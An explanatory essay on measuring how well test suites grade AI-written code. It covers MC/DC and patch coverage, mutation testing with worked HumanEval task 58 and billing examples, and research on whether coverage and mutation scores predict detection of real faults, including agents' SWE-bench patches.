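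A tester can show that a condition independently affects the outcome by finding two tests that differ only in that condition and give different outcomes. TF and FF do this for A, and FT and FF do it for B. In the NASA fragment, MC/DC would require a test in which `x > 1` is true and `y == 0` is false, such as x = 2, y = 1, z = 4. The correct code leaves z at 4, while the version with the mistaken `or` produces 3.

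MC/DC is a compromise between thoroughness and the number of tests. A decision with n independent conditions has 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report counts for about 20,000 Boolean expressions in airborne software from five aircraft units. About 81% of the expressions had only one condition, so decision coverage was enough for them, but two expressions had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests per second would take about 22 years, whereas MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

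Aviation regulators require more coverage where a failure would be more dangerous. Under DO-178B, the guidance the tutorial explains, software at levels A to C needs full statement coverage, levels A and B also need decision coverage, and only level A needs MC/DC. Level A is for software whose failure could prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely. The later version, DO-178C, kept the MC/DC requirement for level A.

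### Measuring coverage of a patch

For a repository task, coverage of the whole codebase says little about one patch, which may change a few lines out of hundreds of thousands. The useful figure is coverage of the changed code and the code connected to it. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, measure this as a first step towards adding tests to SWE-bench. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find the changed lines that can run, leaving out comments and blank lines.
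2. Find the lines connected to them by program slicing, which traces how values and decisions in one part of a program affect another. A backward slice finds the lines that supply values to the changed code, and a forward slice finds the lines that use its results.
3. Run the tests with a coverage tool, and divide the number of relevant lines that ran by the number of relevant lines.
4. List the relevant lines that no test ran.

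Suppose a shop's billing function crashes on unknown discount codes, and a patch fixes it by changing the line that looks up the rate:

```python
def bill(prices, code):
    code = code.strip()           # feeds the changed line
    rate = RATES.get(code, 0)     # changed
    off = sum(prices) * rate      # depends on it
    if off > 50:                  # depends on it
        off = 50                  # depends on it
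    print(len(prices), "items")   # unrelated
    return sum(prices) - off      # depends on it
```

Six lines in the body are relevant. Suppose a test bills one item priced at 100 with an unknown code and checks that the total is 100. It fails before the patch and passes after it, but runs only five of the six lines, so coverage is 83%. The list from step 4 is more useful than the percentage, because it shows the tester that a case in which the discount exceeds 50 is missing.

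Yu, Cao and colleagues follow connections only within the same function or class, because analysing the whole program would take too much computation. They acknowledge that this can miss dependencies between modules. Patches that only delete code need separate treatment, since the deleted lines can't run in the new version. One option is to run the tests on the old version and check whether they reach those lines.

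It also matters which tests provided the coverage. A pass-to-pass test may run a changed line while checking something else, so the line counts as covered even if nothing checks the new behaviour. Measuring each test separately avoids some of this confusion. *Predicting Code Coverage without Execution* (2023) does this for HumanEval, and reports that a task's tests may together cover most of the function while each assertion covers only part of it. According to Wu and colleagues, TDD-Bench Verified, a benchmark for writing tests, reports coverage of the changed code separately from whether a test fails before the fix and passes after it.

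### Whose code to measure

Coverage of the reference solution is the same whichever agent is being graded, so the benchmark's makers can measure it once per task. If the reference solution handles a special case in its own branch and no test runs that branch, any agent's solution might get that case wrong and still pass.

An agent's solution can have code with no counterpart in the reference, as in this answer to HumanEval's task 58, which asks for the sorted common elements of two lists:

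```python
def common(l1, l2):
    if len(l1) > 1000:
        return []
    return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
```

The four official tests never run `return []`, which gives a wrong answer for long lists that share elements. Measuring coverage of the agent's solution, rather than the reference solution, can reveal this line. Aviation engineers measure coverage partly because tests written from the requirements may never reach code that serves no requirement, and such code could do something nobody intended. An unrun line in an agent's solution may also be a harmless precaution, so it is a reason to inspect the code but not enough to reject it.

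Two correct programs can get different coverage from the same tests. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of software that monitors a stop light. One programmer might check directly whether the red light is on, while another might infer that it is on when neither green nor yellow is. Tests with only a red light and a green light achieve full condition coverage of the first version. In the second, they never make the yellow condition true, so they would miss a mistake in how it handles yellow.

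### Full coverage of a wrong answer

ChatGPT's wrong answer to task 58 has three statements and no decisions, so it has no branches or conditions for a test to miss. Any call that finishes runs all three statements, so even the test with an empty second list achieves full statement and path coverage.

The input that exposes the fault, [6, 8, 1] for both lists, would produce the same coverage report as the passing tests, so a tester trying to raise coverage would have no reason to add it. The difference in behavior arises inside Python's own code for storing sets, which coverage.py doesn't measure.

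Measuring coverage of the reference solution wouldn't help either. HumanEval's version finds the shared elements with two nested loops. The first official test alone runs all its statements and branches, including the sorting step, but ChatGPT's function still passes that test.

### Requirements with no code

The other wrong answer to task 58, `list(set(l1) & set(l2))`, never sorts the result. Its only statement runs in every test, so a coverage tool reports no missed lines. Coverage measures only code that exists, so a solution can have full coverage and still leave out part of the task. Coverage of the reference solution can help only if the reference implements the missing requirement.

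For the same reason, engineers following DO-178B write tests from the requirements first and measure coverage afterwards. If the tests never run some of the code, the engineers look for the cause, and any test they add must also come from the requirements. Guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues quote warns that people who write tests from the code naturally tend to take its actual output as the expected result. A test written that way for ChatGPT's function could record [8, 1, 6] as the right answer for [6, 8, 1]. The test would then pass despite the fault and fail if someone fixed it.

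### Coverage as a target

A test can also raise coverage without checking any result:

```python
def test_common():
    common([1], [1])
```

This test runs all of ChatGPT's function and passes as long as nothing crashes. It would also pass if the function always returned an empty list. A team that has to reach a coverage target can do so with tests like this, and so can a language model told to cover every line.

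High coverage is also easy to reach on small programs. *CodeT* (2022) reports that HumanEval's reference solutions average 6.30 statements and 4.42 branches. Tests written by four of the five models in that study averaged more than 94% coverage, which the paper attributes partly to the short solutions and the large number of tests.

Newer models also reach near-maximum coverage on larger units of code. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) had ten model configurations write tests for 100 classes, using four prompts. Among the suites that ran successfully, line and branch coverage was at or near the maximum for every combination of model and prompt. Coverage therefore couldn't be used to rank the combinations, although they differed in how many planted faults their tests caught.

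### What low and high coverage establish

Low coverage can prove that a suite is too weak. If no test runs a line of the reference solution, the suite will still accept the program without that line. The altered program is wrong if any valid input needs the line. In the billing example, deleting the cap on discounts has no effect on the test with the unknown code. The suite would therefore accept a program that charges a customer with a 10% discount 900 instead of 950 on a bill of 1,000.

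High coverage rules out this way of getting a wrong program past the tests, but it doesn't show whether any test would fail if a line the tests run were wrong. Testers can find out by changing the line and rerunning the tests.

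## Mutation testing: planting faults to see whether the tests notice

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the test suite on every copy. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and the mutant survives if they all pass. For a suite that grades AI-written code, a surviving mutant that behaves wrongly is direct evidence of a gap, because an agent that submitted the same code would pass.

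### The procedure

1. Choose the program to change. For grading, this is normally the reference solution, so that the result applies to the task and not to one agent's answer. The unchanged program must pass every test, or a failure on a mutant means nothing.
2. Apply mutation operators, which are rules for making changes, such as "replace `<` with `<=`". Each mutant normally gets one change.
3. Run the tests on each mutant. Some changes create endless loops, so the tool needs a limit. Acree (1980), whose thesis *On Mutation* describes a tool for the business language COBOL, stopped a mutant once it had executed three times as many statements as the original program.
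4. Set aside the equivalent mutants. These behave exactly like the original, so no correct test can kill them.
5. Compute the mutation score from the number of mutants M, the number of equivalent mutants E and the number of killed mutants K:

mutation score = K / (M − E)

6. Read each survivor as a question about a missing test. If changing `>` to `>=` makes no test fail, for example, the tests miss an edge case, as a 2026 post on the programming site ploeh blog points out.

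The choice of operators decides which faults the tool can plant. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, describe the system at Google, which uses five:

| Operator | Example |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic operator replacement | `a + b` becomes `a - b` |
| Logical connector replacement | `a and b` becomes `a` |
| Relational operator replacement | `a > b` becomes `a >= b` |
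| Unary operator insertion | `b` becomes `not b` |
| Statement block removal | A statement disappears |

Tools for Python offer other mutation operators. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists operators that make a function return `None`, run a loop backwards, swap `break` and `continue`, or replace the length of a list with 0.

### Six mutants of task 58

A one-line reference solution for HumanEval's task 58, the sorted common elements of two lists, is enough to show the procedure at work:

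```python
def common(l1, l2):
    return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
```

The `&` keeps the elements in both sets. Three mutants replace it with `|` (elements in either set), `-` (elements in the first set only) or `^` (elements in exactly one of the sets). A fourth sorts in reverse, a fifth swaps `set(l1)` and `set(l2)`, and a sixth replaces `sorted` with `list`, which drops the sorting. The table shows what each mutant returns for HumanEval's second test, where the right answer is [2, 3]. It also shows how each does on all four official tests and on the input that Liu and colleagues added.

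| Mutant | Result for [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | Four official tests | [6, 8, 1] as both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements in either set | [2, 3, 5, 8] | Killed | Survives |
| Elements in the first set only | [5, 8] | Killed | Killed |
| Elements in exactly one set | [5, 8] | Killed | Killed |
| Reverse sort | [3, 2] | Killed | Killed |
| Swapped sets | [2, 3] | Survives | Survives |
| No sort | [2, 3] | Survives | Killed |

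Swapping the sets doesn't change which elements they share, and the result is sorted anyway, so that mutant is equivalent. The official tests kill four of the other five, for a score of 80%.

The remaining survivor, `list(set(l1) & set(l2))`, is the wrong answer from *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, and it has the same fault as ChatGPT's. To catch it, a test needs shared elements that Python stores out of order. Only Liu and colleagues' input has them, and adding it raises the score to 5 out of 5.

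Unlike a coverage report, the surviving mutant gives a tester a reason to add that input. But the input couldn't replace the official tests, because its two lists are identical. The elements in either list are then the same as the elements in both, so the mutant that uses `|` passes.

Finding the useful surviving mutant also depends on having a mutation operator that can drop the sort. A tool limited to Google's five mutation operators would have missed it, because they change operators in the code or remove whole statements and never swap one function call for another.

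### Three conditions for a kill

A test kills a mutant only if three things happen. The test must reach the changed code, which is the only condition that coverage measures. The change must then make some value, or the program's next step, differ from the original. Finally, that difference must affect something the test checks.

The test of the billing function from the section on coverage can fail each of them. Its discount is 0, below the function's cap of 50, and it checks only the total. All three of these mutants survive it:

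| Original | Mutant | Why it survives |
|---|---|---|
| `off = 50` | `off = 60` | The line never runs, because the discount is below the cap |
| `return sum(prices) - off` | `return sum(prices) + off` | The line runs, but adding 0 gives the same total as subtracting 0 |
| `print(len(prices), "items")` | `print(len(prices) + 1, "items")` | The printed count is wrong, but the test checks only the total |

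A second test with a 10% discount on a bill of 1,000 should give 950. The mutant with the higher cap returns 940 and the one with the plus sign returns 1,050, so the test kills both. To kill the third, a tester has to add a check on the printed text rather than try more inputs.

Petrović and colleagues give a Java example of a missing check. A function creates a buffer, copies some content into it and returns it. The tests run every line but never check the buffer's contents, so a mutant without the copying line survives.

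### Why small faults might be enough

Nobody can plant every possible fault, so mutation testing relies on two assumptions from *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write code that is correct or differs from correct code in simple ways. The coupling effect is that tests which detect simple faults also detect most complex ones.

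Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, set out what would follow if the first assumption were strictly true. Suppose a program passes its tests, and the tests distinguish it from every nearby program that behaves differently. Suppose also that one of the nearby programs is correct. That correct program passes the tests too, so the tests don't distinguish it from the original. The two must therefore behave identically, which means the original is also correct.

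Acree gives a case where this works perfectly. If a program and its correct version are both known to compute polynomials of degree below five, agreement on five different inputs proves they are the same. For ordinary software, the set of nearby programs is vague and far too large to run. The coupling effect is supposed to let a tester run only the single-change mutants instead.

*Mutation testing its days in the limelight are over* (2021), a post on the software engineering research blog The Shape of Code, is sceptical about the first assumption. It calls it a fundamental concern whether mutation operators change code in ways that represent programmers' mistakes, and notes that researchers often cite the competent programmer hypothesis in reply. But a nearly correct program can still have faults that don't look like swapped operators. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović,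 Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), a second paper by the Google team, cites a comparison in which a typical real fault involved more pieces of code than a mutant does, and rarely matched a mutant from the traditional operators.

In grading, the assumption has to hold for agents' wrong solutions, and these have to be close to the reference, not just to some correct program. ChatGPT's answer to task 58 is close to a correct program, since returning the sorted list directly would fix it. But HumanEval's reference finds the shared elements with nested loops, and an agent that uses a different method can make mistakes that have no counterpart in the reference.

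### Evidence for the coupling effect

Researchers usually test the coupling effect by writing tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant with one change, then running them on mutants that combine two or more changes. In *The Theory of Composite Faults*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce summarise experiments of this kind by Lipton and by the software engineer Jeff Offutt. Tests written for single changes killed up to 99% of the sampled mutants with two changes, and 99% of those with three.

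Acree had obtained an even stronger result with COBOL. He ran 1,090,000 complex mutants, most of them built from six programs of 146 to 619 lines, and only 45 non-equivalent ones escaped the tests. Random combinations are easy to catch, though, because most of them break the program badly. For a harder test, Acree chose pairs of changes to statements that used the same data. Of these pairs, 23 out of 60,000 escaped, compared with 7 out of 300,000 random pairs, a rate about 16 times as high. Acree also wrote all the tests himself, so the experiment can't show how much the result depends on the tester.

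Gopinath and colleagues explain why one fault rarely hides another. Suppose a fault passes a wrong value to a second piece of faulty code. The second piece hides the first fault only if it turns that value into the right output. If it has n equally likely outputs, the chance of that is 1/n, which is 0.1% for a thousand outputs but 50% for a true-or-false result. Acree's data fit this pattern, as all 45 escapes were changes to logical tests.

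Real code doesn't pick its outputs at random, so Gopinath and colleagues also measured the effect in 25 projects. A test that detected an isolated fault also detected it in combination with other faults more than 99% of the time. But the theory requires faults that can be separated into successive steps. For example, the Python line `x, y = y, x` swaps two variables, and changing both names on the right produces `x, y = x, y`, which does nothing. Gopinath and colleagues treat such a pair of changes as a new fault because its behaviour doesn't follow from the two changes separately.

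They also repeat Offutt's distinction between two claims. Earlier research supports the narrower one, that tests for simple mutants catch combinations of those mutants. It gives less support to the broader one, that such tests catch complex faults in general. An agent that misunderstands the task can produce a program that isn't a combination of small changes to the reference, and these experiments don't cover that case. How well mutation scores predict the detection of real faults is a separate empirical question.

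### Equivalent mutants

The billing function also has an equivalent mutant. The function caps the discount at 50 if it is greater than 50, and a mutation operator might change `off > 50` to `off >= 50`. The two versions take different branches only when the discount is exactly 50, and the mutant then sets it to 50, so the result is always the same.

No general method can identify all equivalent mutants. If a program runs a computation and then returns 1, a mutant that returns 2 instead is equivalent exactly when the computation never finishes. A method that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any given computation finishes, which is provably impossible.

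Budd and colleagues showed that test generation has the same limit. No tool can always produce tests that distinguish a program from every non-equivalent program near it, because running those tests would decide whether the programs are equivalent. Howden made a similar argument about test sets that reveal every error.

Equivalent mutants are a small share of all mutants, but their share of the survivors grows as tests are added, because tests can remove only the other mutants. About 1.7% of the nearly 54,000 single-change mutants of Acree's six programs were equivalent. In the task 58 example, one of the two survivors was equivalent.

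Testers have three main ways of dealing with them:

- Rules can recognise some patterns. In Java, a collection's size is never negative, so changing `size() == 0` to `size() <= 0` always gives an equivalent mutant. Google's tool has 13 rules of this kind, including one for code that only stores results to save time.
- People can inspect the survivors. Acree gave two programmers, both experienced with mutation tools, 50 mutants from each of four programs and made them decide on every one. Each was right about 80% of the time. They wrongly called 14% and 11% of the non-equivalent mutants equivalent.
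- The tester can leave the question open and divide by all the mutants. This gives a score that is too low, or exactly right if none is equivalent. For task 58, it would be 4 out of 6, or 67%.

Calling a non-equivalent mutant equivalent is the more harmful mistake, because it raises the score and removes a real gap from the list. A tester who tried the unsorted mutant of task 58 on a few small numbers could easily conclude that Python returns them in order and call the mutant equivalent. The official tests would then appear to score 4 out of 4.

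Language models also mistake killable mutants for equivalent ones. In *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini try to kill mutants from ten Python projects. In one version, the model stated a hypothesis about how the mutant behaved, ran an experiment on the original program and the mutant, and repeated this up to ten times. It could also declare the mutant equivalent. This version led the model to declare more mutants equivalent when it found no test, but most of those mutants weren't equivalent. Newer models may judge better than GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, but a failed search for a test is still weak evidence that none exists.

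### Redundant mutants and inflated scores

Mutant A is redundant if every test that kills another mutant, B, also kills A. Redundant mutants add to the count without requiring any further tests.

Three of the five non-equivalent mutants of task 58 are redundant. A test that kills the mutant with no sort must have at least two shared elements, since a list with fewer can't be out of order. Any such test also kills the mutant that sorts in reverse and the mutants that use `-` and `^`, which return none of the shared elements. Tests that kill the mutant with no sort and the one that uses `|` therefore kill all five.

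The official tests kill one of those two, so removing the redundant mutants lowers the score from 80% to 50%. Adding easy mutants to the original five would raise it. With nine that fail every test, such as one that always returns `None`, the score would be 13 out of 14, or 93%. The test suite would be the same in all three cases, and ChatGPT's wrong answer would still pass.

A mutation score is most useful for comparing test suites on the same set of mutants. A score of 90% on one task and 80% on another doesn't show that the first task has better tests. For a benchmark, the list of surviving mutants is often more informative than the score.

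### The cost and how to reduce it

The basic running time of mutation testing is the number of mutants multiplied by the time it takes to run the tests. Acree found that the number of mutants grows roughly with the square of the program's length, mainly because his tool replaced each variable with every other suitable variable. His 146-line program had 1,098 mutants and his 619-line program had 28,275. Running a one-minute test suite in full on each of the 28,275 mutants would take almost 20 days on one machine.

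Some shortcuts reduce running time without affecting the result. The tool can stop testing a mutant at the first failing test, since one failure is enough to kill it. It can also use coverage data to run only the tests that reach the changed line. If no test reaches that line, the mutant will survive, so the tool doesn't need to run any tests on it.

Using only a sample of the mutants saves more work. Acree wrote tests to kill a random 10% of the substitution mutants, plus all the mutants of other types. In all six programs, these tests also killed at least 99.7% of the full set. Tests that only ran every statement did much worse, leaving about a third of the mutants alive in one program. According to Petrović and colleagues, later studies also found that a random 10% was almost as effective as the full set, and that more sophisticated ways of choosing the sample brought little or no gain.

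Those studies looked at samples as a guide for writing new tests. A sample can also estimate an existing suite's score. If the tests kill 80 of 100 randomly chosen mutants, the true score is probably within about 8 points of 80%. But a sample may omit the one survivor that matters. A random three of task 58's six mutants, for example, would omit the unsorted one half the time. For short functions like HumanEval's, running every mutant takes so little compute that sampling is unnecessary.

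### Google's practice: a few mutants in each code review

When Petrović and colleagues described Google's system in 2021, the company had about two billion lines of code and ran more than 500 million tests a day. Calculating a mutation score for all of it took too much computing power, and they had found no way to present a score that developers could act on, so they showed developers individual mutants instead.

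The tool starts work when a developer sends a change for review. It mutates only changed lines that the tests already run, with at most one mutant per line, and skips code that nobody would want to test in this way. It then runs the tests and displays a random selection of the surviving mutants next to the code, up to a limit of seven times the number of files in the change. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask for a test, or "Not useful" to reject the mutant.

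In a sample of 5,000 changes, the traditional method would have produced a median of 820 mutants per change. Allowing only one mutant per line reduced the median to 77, and also leaving out uninteresting code reduced it to 7.

At first, developers rated only 15% of the mutants as worth acting on. One unhelpful mutant changed the initial capacity of a Java list from 64 to 16. A test could detect this, but it would check an internal choice that callers don't rely on, and it would fail whenever someone changed that choice for a good reason. Rules against mutating log messages, time limits and configuration settings raised the share of useful mutants to about 80%, and later rules raised it to 89%. These ratings cover only about 3% of the mutants that developers saw.

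The displayed mutants led to new tests. Petrović and colleagues found that the median change had one surviving mutant on display when the review began and none when it ended. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more likely its tests were to kill new ones. Projects chose whether to take part, so this wasn't a randomised experiment, but the researchers checked several other explanations, such as larger changes, and rejected them.

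Benchmark makers can copy only part of this practice. Mutating only the changed lines suits repository tasks, where the reference solution is itself a change. Filtering matters even more in grading, because a test that requires a list capacity of 64 would reject correct solutions. The limit of one mutant per line is riskier. Petrović and colleagues justify it by showing that on more than 90% of lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none. The reference solution for task 58 is an exception. Its six mutants all change the same line, and a tool that picked one at random would miss the unsorted mutant five times out of six.

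### Mutants written by language models

An operator makes the same kind of change wherever its pattern occurs, whether or not a programmer would make that mistake there. Engineers at Facebook tried to improve on this with Mutation Monkey. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes how the tool semi-automatically learns operators and the contexts in which to apply them. The Google team reports that Facebook derived its operators from past changes that had introduced bugs, and that the resulting mutants survived more often but applied to less of the code.

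Language models can write mutants without a fixed list of operators. µBERT, an early tool, hides a small piece of the program and has a model trained on code predict what belongs there. Predictions that differ from the original become mutants. LLMorpheus replaces a piece of code with a placeholder and asks a model for replacements that would introduce a bug. Li and colleagues describe both tools' mutants as more natural and better fitted to the surrounding code than those from fixed operators. In Meta's ACH, engineers specify the kind of fault they're worried about, and the tool combines mutants with tests written by a language model.

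A model can also rewrite several parts of a function at once. Asked for a plausible mistake in task 58, it might produce this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    return sorted(x for x in l1 if x in l2)
```

This version keeps repeats from the first list, although the task asks for unique elements. It passes all four official tests and the added [6, 8, 1] test, because none of them has a repeated element in its first list. The lists [2, 2] and [2] would expose it, since it returns [2, 2] instead of [2]. The five tests scored 100% on the earlier mutants, but this program still passes them, and none of the single changes to the one-line reference produces it.

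Operators are still useful because they take little compute, produce the same mutants every time, and can cover every place where a pattern occurs. A model's mutants need more filtering because they may fail to run, duplicate one another or be equivalent to the original code. They also vary with the model and the prompt, which makes scores harder to compare. Li and colleagues use both kinds to check the tests in SWE-bench Verified, with operators for small local changes and a model for changes that depend on context.

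### Tools and practice in 2026

Mutation testing is becoming a standard recommendation for teams that use coding agents. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) rated it "Trial" in its regular technology guide in April and raised it to "Adopt" in November. The company argues that AI assistants write many tests that run code without checking much, which inflates coverage. Mutation testing can catch tests that pass regardless of what the code does.

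Thoughtworks names Stryker, Pitest and cargo-mutants as tools for mutation testing. Python programmers can use mutmut, Cosmic Ray or MutPy. The tools are language-specific because they have to parse the code. As ploeh blog notes, a text search for `<` in C# or Java would find the brackets around type names as well as less-than operators.

Coding agents can now do mutation testing without a dedicated tool. According to Thoughtworks, an agent can change the code, run the tests and see whether they fail as part of its normal working loop. Because full runs are slow, Thoughtworks advises developers to limit them to particular packages or to recently changed code, much as Google does. But an agent that improvises its mutants may not keep a full list of them. A benchmark's makers need that list, with the result for each mutant, so that others can repeat the check and dispute which mutants were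 marked as equivalent.

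## Whether coverage and mutation scores predict the detection of real faults

Testers use coverage and mutation scores as indirect measures because they can't count the faults that matter, the ones nobody has found yet. Coverage doesn't count faults, and a mutation score counts only faults that a tool planted. Researchers can check both measures against bugs that developers have already fixed. They run many test suites on the faulty and fixed versions of a program and see whether suites with higher scores are more likely to expose the bug.

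Most of the results are correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Researchers in this field usually call a correlation weak below 0.4, moderate from 0.4 to 0.7 and strong above that.

### Whether mutants behave like real bugs

Andrews and colleagues (2005) used programs with known faults and large pools of tests, and concluded that mutants were similar to real faults. Hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones, so using them may make a test suite look weaker than it is.

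*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali et al., 2014) studied 357 real bugs from five Java programs. It compared the developers' tests from before each fix with the tests from after it, which expose the bug. For 73% of the bugs, the later tests also killed mutants that the earlier ones missed, which means the bug was coupled to those mutants. For the other 27%, a tester trying to kill the remaining mutants would have had no particular reason to write the test that exposes the bug.

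Just and colleagues also used three tools to generate test suites. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) summarises the result as a moderate to strong correlation between killing mutants and exposing the real bug. This correlation remained significant after Just's team controlled for coverage, and it was stronger than the correlation for statement coverage.

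The Google team behind the code-review tool looked back at changes that had introduced high-priority bugs. Their analysis suggests that the tool would have shown the developers a surviving mutant coupled to the bug. Writing a test to kill that mutant could have prevented the bug, though developers don't act on every mutant they see.

### The dispute over suite size

Larger test suites usually run more code, kill more mutants and find more bugs, so a correlation between any two of these might reflect only the number of tests.

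In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tried to separate the two effects. They took five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines and drew random subsets of the developers' own tests: 1,000 subsets with 3 tests each, 1,000 with 10, and so on up to 3,000 tests where a project had enough. For each of the 31,000 resulting suites, they measured coverage and the share of mutants killed. The study therefore compares coverage with mutation scores, not with the detection of real bugs.

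When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored suite size, statement coverage had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.95 with the share of all mutants killed. Part of this correlation is automatic, because tests can't kill a mutant on a line they never run. For this reason, they also calculated the share killed among only the mutants on lines that the tests ran. Coverage had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.83 with this share in four projects and −0.35 in the fifth, a database called HSQLDB, where suites with higher coverage ran a lot of code without killing many mutants in it.

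Comparing only suites of the same size always lowered the correlation. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, the correlation between coverage and the share of all mutants killed fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the comparison. Stricter kinds of coverage made little difference. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but a poor target.

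They treated every mutant that the developers' full test suite missed as equivalent, up to 35% of the mutants in one project. Some of these were probably real faults that the tests overlooked, which makes this shortcut a problem for anyone applying the result to grading.

Papadakis and colleagues applied the same approach to mutation scores and real bugs in 2018. According to Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, Papadakis's team pooled developer-written and generated tests for 231 bugs, and for each bug drew 10,000 random suites of fixed sizes and 10,000 of varying sizes. The correlation between killing mutants and exposing the bug was moderate to strong when they ignored suite size, but negligible to weak when they held it fixed. They concluded that suite size accounted for much of the apparent relationship.

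By contrast, a 2014 study of 250 Java projects found that once its statistical model included coverage, adding the number of tests didn't improve the prediction of how many mutants a suite would kill. Inozemtseva and Holmes objected that coverage and size are so closely related that adding one to a model that already includes the other improves it little. The 2014 study compared whole projects with one another, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites within a project.

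An invented example shows how the treatment of suite size can change the answer. Suppose a program has one real bug, and one test in 50 exposes it. A tool creates 200 mutants, one of which is detected by exactly the tests that expose the bug. A researcher draws equal numbers of random 10-test and 100-test suites.

| | 10 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average mutation score | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of exposing the bug | 18% | 87% |

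Suppose also that the scores of suites of the same size have a standard deviation of 5 points, for reasons unrelated to the bug. Across all the suites, the correlation between a suite's score and whether it exposes the bug is then about 0.66. Among suites of the same size, it's only about 0.04, because killing the mutant that matches the bug adds half a point to the score, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 5 points.

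The low correlation is correct, and it's a good reason not to read much into a small difference between two scores. But it doesn't show that one of the mutants matches the bug perfectly. A tester who adds tests until no mutant survives is certain to expose the bug, and a tester who looks at the right mutant can expose it with one test. A tester who chose tests at random would need 149 for a 95% chance of exposing it.

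Chen, Gopinath and colleagues argue that test suite size is neither a confounding variable nor something experimenters should hold fixed. They cite earlier work that found it practically impossible to get large suites with low scores or small suites with high scores. Random suites of a set size also differ from the ones developers build, since developers usually add a test to cover something new.

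In their own experiment, Chen's team built suites more realistically, adding a test only if it raised the score. For each of the same 231 bugs, they built 100 suites for full coverage and another 100 to kill as many mutants as possible. At any given score, the suites built to kill mutants were more likely to expose the bug, but they were also much larger. That comparison alone can't show whether mutants are better guides or just require more tests, so the team proposed a comparison that accounts for size without forcing suites to have unrealistic sizes.

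The dispute matters less for benchmark makers because they don't need to keep the number of tests fixed. If surviving mutants lead them to add tests, and the larger suite rejects more wrong programs, mutation testing has helped, whether or not the score predicts fault detection at a fixed suite size.

### When language models write the tests

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated both studies of suite size with tests written by 11 language models. They gave each model 318 Java methods in which developers had fixed a bug, and collected more than 100,000 tests. They counted a bug as detected if at least one test passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

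The table shows correlations with bug detection for tests that the models wrote after seeing the fixed code.

| Comparison | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Between models, all tests | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Between models, 10 tests per suite | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Between groups of suites by one model | Weak | Weak |

Here, fixing the number of tests made little difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because a model writes as many tests as a method seems to need, while the earlier researchers drew tests at random from a whole project's collection. The exact values are uncertain because the comparison between models has only 13 data points, including two each from the two models that ran both with and without extended reasoning.

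The results were much worse when the models were given the buggy code. Coverage then had only a weak correlation with bug detection in every comparison. One buggy method for comparing text wrongly distinguished "abc" from the same three letters stored in another type of object. The model treated this behaviour as intended and wrote a test that requires it. Mutation testing isn't possible in this situation because it needs tests that pass on the unchanged program.

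Benchmark makers are closer to the favourable case because they can show the model a reference solution. They could reasonably use branch coverage or mutation scores to choose which model should write their tests. But the scores don't reliably show which of that model's test suites are strong. And if the reference solution is wrong, the tests may treat its mistake as correct behaviour.

### Whether agents' mistakes resemble mutants

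All of these studies used mutants or bugs that human programmers had introduced. To see what kinds of mistakes agents make, Yu, Cao and colleagues classified 100 patches by coding agents as part of their work on SWE-ABS. All 100 had passed the official SWE-bench tests but failed the stronger tests that the researchers had added. Two authors judged the cause of each failure independently and then settled their disagreements:

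- 47 had logic errors.
- 35 were incomplete fixes.
- 7 mixed up types of data.
- 6 mishandled boundary cases, such as empty inputs.
- 1 was off by one.
- 4 had other errors.

Yu, Cao and colleagues infer that modern models have largely solved surface-level correctness. Their sample can't show this, because the official tests had already filtered out patches with easily caught mistakes. The sample was also limited to faults that the researchers' added tests exposed. The patches are still useful for judging mutation testing, because they contain the kinds of mistakes that existing tests miss.

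The classification gives another reason to doubt classical mutation operators, because the small slips they imitate are rare in this sample. Tests that catch such slips may still miss a logic error.

One of the logic errors shows how this can happen. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button, which copies an existing object. The issue was that the button depended on permission to change objects instead of permission to add them. An agent's patch required both permissions. The table compares this patch with a simple mutant that changes the correct code to check the wrong permission.

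| User's permissions | Correct code | Mutant: checks "change" | Agent's patch: checks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add and change | Button shown | Button shown | Button shown |
| Change only | Button hidden | Button shown | Button hidden |
| Add only | Button shown | Button hidden | Button hidden |

The official tests never checked that a user without permission to change objects could see the button. A suite that covers only the first two users kills the mutant in the table and mutants that reverse or remove the permission check, but it accepts the agent's patch. The patch differs from the correct code by only a few words, but those words add a condition, which operators that only alter or delete existing code can't do.

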